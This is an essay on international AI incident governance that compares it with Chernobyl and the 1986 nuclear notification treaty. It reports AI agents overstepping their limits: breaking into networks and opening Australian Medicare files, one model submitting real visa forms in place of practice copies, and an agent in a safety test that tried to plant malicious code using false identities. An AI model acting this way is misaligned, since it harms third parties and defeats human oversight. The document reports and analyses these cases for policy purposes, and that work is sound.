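In 1986 Swedish scientists could tell that the dust on an air filter came from a reactor, and they used wind records to work out roughly where the reactor was. An AI agent leaves no evidence that distinctive. Its victim may find stolen passwords and the address of a rented computer, but a human hacker could have left the same evidence. Australia learned that an agent had opened its Medicare files only because OpenAI disclosed it.

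Even when the system is known, several countries may share responsibility for it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, which anyone can download and adapt. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the American company's legal obligations are unsettled.

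Rivals who cannot agree that AI caused a disaster are unlikely to draw a common lesson from it. A government that wants to hide an AI accident also has less to fear than Moscow did, since the Politburo knew that foreigners would detect the radioactive cloud. But an honest notice is more useful when outsiders cannot work out the facts for themselves. Companies also keep detailed records of what their agents do. METR could count the messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged before attacking Hugging Face, whereas investigators of Chernobyl argued for years about the last few seconds before the explosion. Attribution is therefore hard without the developer's help but may be fairly easy with it.

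Governments may also see the danger and blame someone else for it. After Chernobyl, Western governments could blame Soviet design and secrecy. By 2023, American analysts were making a similar argument about AI. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, attributed Chernobyl to simple safety failures and "authoritarian crisis bungling". But American companies were responsible for the break-ins disclosed in 2026, so Washington could not easily dismiss them as a Chinese problem. Chinese developers may have had similar accidents and kept quiet about them.

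The most worrying difference from Chernobyl is that an AI accident may display an ability that rivals want. An agent that got into hundreds of well-defended networks would frighten governments, but it would also show their armed forces what such an agent can do. The United States has already treated one dangerous capability as something to deny to others. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, a government directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. A large accident could prompt the same reaction. In the game of racing and restraint, it would raise the prize along with the expected harm, and a frightened government might race harder.

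### Warning as the nearest remedy

Countries agreed quickly in 1986 on rules for warning each other of nuclear accidents, partly because both Cold War blocs already belonged to the IAEA, which had drafts ready. No AI body has comparable membership and standing. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, even talks on military AI are divided among the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits, the third of which was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026.

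Governments have usable wording for an agreement on AI incidents but few places to negotiate one. American and European laws already define some incidents, and researchers have proposed international schemes. The Future Society, a policy institute, has set out six pillars for handling AI incidents across borders, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). Without an institution to host the talks, dozens of states are unlikely to agree on a treaty within five months, as they did after Chernobyl. This hardly affects an arrangement between Washington and Beijing, which need only two offices and a telephone line. But that arrangement would give no right of notification to countries in the position Sweden held in 1986, such as Australia, whose files an American AI agent opened.

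Private companies also hold most of the facts about AI accidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments are demanding change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends that government agencies be able to judge claims about AI capabilities without relying entirely on company assurances. A company may hide an accident to protect its share price or its lead over competitors, leaving its government unable to warn anyone. Unlike a Soviet plant director, however, a company can alert a foreign government without its own government's permission, as OpenAI did when it told Australia about the Medicare files.

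The US government has begun asking AI developers for the facts about incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government. If this works, American officials will have information about incidents to pass on to Beijing. But the defence department will also shape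 what companies report, which may make both sides more guarded.

After a serious AI accident, countries would find it harder to help each other than to warn each other. Foreign doctors can treat burns after a nuclear accident without learning how the reactor works. Stopping a runaway AI agent might require its developer's engineers to explain how they control it, and the victim to give them access to its networks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, found that sharing more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The US and China could therefore exchange short notices through a shared channel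 for years before either government let the other's specialists help with an emergency.

### What a slowdown would need

After Chernobyl, governments could make rules for reactors and leave warheads out. They cannot separate civil and military AI as easily, because one model can serve a hospital, a bank and an army. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are already part of American military infrastructure, according to an article republished by Transcend, a peace research network. A fault that appears in a hospital may therefore also be present in a command centre, so governments could learn more from a civil accident. But they would also find it harder to agree on rules, because a promise to explain the fault could reveal a weakness in a military system, and a cap on training would limit the army as well as the hospital. The United States firmly kept weapons out of the duty to warn in 1986,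 so governments would probably treat the overlap mostly as a reason to refuse an agreement.

A limit would also have to look fair to the country in second place. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to entrench American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* compares the Soviet rejection with China's response to calls for an AI slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* also reports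 a Chinese suspicion that others could use such a slowdown to hamper Chinese developers. An accident would not remove this objection, because a country that is behind when development stops would remain behind.

Safer systems might even speed up the race. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz also reviews, found that investing in safety can raise overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The Soviet refit of the RBMKs is a milder example, because it made the reactors easier to keep using.

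An accident can also bring restraint through voters and investors instead of diplomats. CNAS (2025) cites a statistical analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. These figures do not separate the effects of the accidents from those of the economic pressures that were already leading American companies to cancel reactors. Still, Italy's referendum shows that public reaction could change a country's aims without a treaty.

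A similar reaction against AI could lead to bans on particular uses or to much stricter licensing, but it would be harder to sustain in the countries that lead in AI. When Italy closed its reactors, it lost electricity but did not give a rival a military advantage. An American government that halted the training of new models would have to persuade voters that China would not overtake the United States. The prediction that an accident would produce a communication channel instead of a slowdown is therefore stronger for agreements between rivals than for individual countries' domestic policies.

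### The "Chernobyl moment" of July 2026

In early July 2026 news sites in several countries reported that AI researchers feared a "Chernobyl moment". The Russian-language page of the Ukrainian magazine Focus carried the tag "new research", but the reports seem to go back to a remark made at or around a conference, not to a study. The Polish article *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (Spider's Web, 2026) credits the American magazine *Wired*, which had covered a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took part remotely, told *Wired* that nearly everyone in the field agreed AI did not need a Chernobyl moment of its own. The Slovenian article *Znanstvenike skrbi, da se bo ponovil Černobil* (2026) places the remark at the conference itself.

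Casper did not describe what such an event would look like. Both articles took him to mean a disaster followed by a lasting loss of public trust. The Greek site Flash presented the idea more like an expert report, adding proposals for compulsory safety tests, independent audits and international cooperation comparable to nuclear agreements. Casper's remark supports none of this detail, and it was based on his impression of what his colleagues think, not on a survey.

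According to the two articles, researchers worried partly that an accident would hold back a technology they valued, much as the delegates in Vienna worried about the future of nuclear power in 1986. People with that worry have good reason to support warnings and safety tests, but less reason to support a halt.

### Waiting for a warning shot

People who work on AI policy often call an accident of this kind a warning shot, meaning an event bad enough to reveal a larger danger but not too bad to recover from. Some expect it to lead to agreements that are impossible now. Tran suggests that a very fast crisis, such as an automated escalation between armed forces, might open a "narrow but consequential window" for cooperative safeguards or binding limits if no government could cope alone. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe found such a window between 1944 and 1951, when governments seriously discussed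 nuclear proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

History only partly supports the hope that a serious AI accident would lead to international cooperation. Early efforts to bring nuclear weapons under international control ended with the Baruch Plan rejected and an arms race under way. After Chernobyl, states accepted a treaty duty to warn each other because the harm had crossed borders, its cause was clear, an institution could convene them, and the remedy was easy to adopt. Governments could also agree to limit CFCs because companies had substitutes to sell. A more capable AI model has no obvious substitute, so after a serious accident there would probably be the same gap between what governments fear and what they are willing to give up.

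Others object to waiting at all. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, argues that once an incident is too big to ignore, it is probably too late to intervene, according to Omni's *AI-forskaren*. His argument would apply to an AI system that people could not switch off, but not to a blackout that engineers could repair in a week. It therefore depends on how quickly AI accidents are likely to become irreversible. Nobody knows this, which is a good reason not to rely on a warning shot.

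Those who want limits before an accident disagree about how far to go. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. According to the newsletter AInauten, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants governments to require a licence and minimum safety standards before anyone builds or releases an advanced AI system, as they do for nuclear plants and aircraft. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it depends on.

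The focus on chips is sound because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical things that few companies can make. Inspectors could count them more easily than they could examine software. But being able to check a limit does not make governments want to set one. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, found that most efforts to govern AI stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the most advanced capabilities or military use.

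Governments have occasionally agreed on limits before a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither superpower gave up much by signing it, because missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control. Russell's licences look more achievable than a global shutdown, since one country can introduce them alone, though it would still worry about falling behind competitors elsewhere.

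### A 1986 treaty for AI

An article in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* proposes an AI notification system modelled on the 1986 treaty, according to a Persian summary in the Iranian agency Mehr News. Governments, large AI companies and companies that rent out computing power might have to report serious incidents with cross-border effects. Each would name a person responsible for handling the incident and give victims the technical information they need.

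The summary illustrates the need for notification with an attack on a French company by an agent running in a data centre in the Gulf. The company knows only that somebody powerful has broken in from a third party's computers. The French government must quickly decide whether it is facing criminals, a test that has got out of control or a foreign intelligence operation. If it guesses wrong, it might impose sanctions or launch a cyberattack in return. This example makes a stronger case for notification than the comparison with fallout, because once Sweden had measured the cloud, it was in no danger of mistaking it for an attack.

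Giving companies duties too would repair a weakness of the 1986 model, which binds only states. But each state would have to pass its own law requiring companies to report, and a company could run its agents in a country without one. Covering data centres in many countries would help, because their owners can see unusual activity even when a developer doesn't report it. However, the owners may not know what a customer's software is doing, and customers will not want them to look too closely.

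A treaty would also need a threshold for which incidents trigger it. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that it is possible to design triggers that identify the incidents in which countries need to coordinate. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* suggests including events in which AI is only one of several plausible causes, since governments may have to act before they are sure of the cause. This would lead to some false alarms, but a rule that required proof would often take effect too late.

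The 1986 notification convention did not define how serious an accident had to be before a country must report it. A rejected Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal would have tied the duty to notify to emergency measures at home. That seems a better approach for AI, because outsiders can verify such measures. The equivalent could be a duty to notify when a company shuts down a model for safety reasons, or when officials tell hospitals or power companies to disconnect one. A company might hesitate to shut a model down if doing so triggered a report, so the rule would also have to cover serious accidents that led to no shutdown.

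### Objections to the analogy

Critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different for such comparisons. According to Hatz, their main arguments are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology develops quickly and unpredictably. A writer in the Greek newspaper To Vima adds that AI systems do not fail the way reactors do, but thinks that in both cases governance cannot keep up with the technology.

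Most of these points are stronger objections to copying a nuclear institution, such as IAEA inspections, than to using the nuclear case to predict how governments would behave. Ministers protect sovereignty and secrets whatever the technology. Disagreement about risk is a more serious problem for the prediction. In 1986 doctors in both blocs knew what radioactive iodine did to a child's thyroid. After an AI accident, some experts would see the first sign of a catastrophe and others an ordinary software fault, and governments could choose the opinion that suited them. This disagreement makes a slowdown even less likely and could also weaken support for a channel.

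Hatz defends the analogy on the ground that it can also teach what will not work, as the failure of the Baruch Plan does.

Homeland Security Newswire's article argues that nuclear accidents happened even though control was simpler because states, not private companies, developed the technology. It takes this to suggest that neither regulation nor international cooperation would meaningfully address AI safety. That conclusion does not follow, because accidents under regulation show that regulation is imperfect, but not how many more there would have been without it.

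### Four AI accidents

Suppose an agent belonging to an American company shuts down hospital networks in three European countries. A treaty closely modelled on the 1986 one would apply, since the harm crossed a border and was clearly significant. The American government would have to notify the three countries as soon as it knew, but it might not learn of the accident quickly. A useful treaty would therefore start the notification period when the company discovers the accident, not when its government does. It would also need domestic rules requiring companies to look for such accidents, because a company that does not check its agents may not discover them. The US–China channel would not help the hospitals in this case. If the agent had shut down Chinese hospitals instead, an American official could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

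Suppose a navy's cyber-defence agent enters a rival's port computers without orders. Governments would probably exclude such systems from a general AI treaty, as they excluded nuclear weapons from their 1986 treaty. That treaty's rule for reactors, which covers military ones too, is a better precedent. If an AI treaty covered a model regardless of who used it, a government could not withhold a fault in the model just because its navy had found it first.

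Rivals have more reason to warn each other about a stray military AI agent than about a civil accident, because a government that stays silent risks retaliation. The same reasoning led to the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear weapons accidents. According to Tom's Hardware, the proposed US–China system could include notice of an autonomous action that the other side might mistake for an attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that specialists have suggested further steps, including human control over major cyberattacks and red lines around nuclear systems.

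The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, expects a treaty on AI in nuclear command systems to take time to negotiate and wants voluntary exchanges to begin in the meantime. It cites the Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War under which states give advance notice of major military activities. Military AI could thus end up with more reliable warnings than civilian AI, but rivals would probably exchange them over a private line that other countries could not use.

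If an American model causes a blackout in Texas and no harm elsewhere, a treaty copied from the 1986 one would not require the United States to notify anyone abroad. Domestic law might require reporting within the country. US legislative proposals described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would require companies to report incidents to a federal department within seven days, and the department to tell Congress about the most serious ones within 48 hours.

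Failing to notify other countries makes less sense for AI than it did for Three Mile Island. The damaged reactor in Pennsylvania was no danger to a power station in Sweden, but power companies in other countries may be running the same model that failed in Texas, and they would need to know within hours. An AI treaty should therefore require notice to countries where people use the system, not only to those where it has done harm.

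The 1986 treaty creates no duty to explain what went wrong in a near miss, where the danger passed without a release. Several AI schemes handle near misses better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents". These are significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits on their task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. The practices apply mainly to training and testing, where many of the accidents of 2026 began.

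There are plenty of near misses to learn from. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so the figure does not show how often ordinary products misbehave. The article calls for a common international record of what each agent was supposed to do, which limit it broke, how people stopped it and what followed.

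In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a stronger system for one country. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would explain in writing why it believes the model is safe. Anything that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could then make every relevant company correct the same fault. But the scheme covers only models already in public use, so it would miss most of the break-ins disclosed in 2026.

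Extending such a duty across borders would be difficult, because a rival could use a full account of how an agent escaped its limits to build a better hacking tool. Developers could instead share the details with each other in confidence, as nuclear operators do through WANO, and give governments a shorter report. However, AI companies routinely compete for the same customers across borders, which nuclear operators seldom do.
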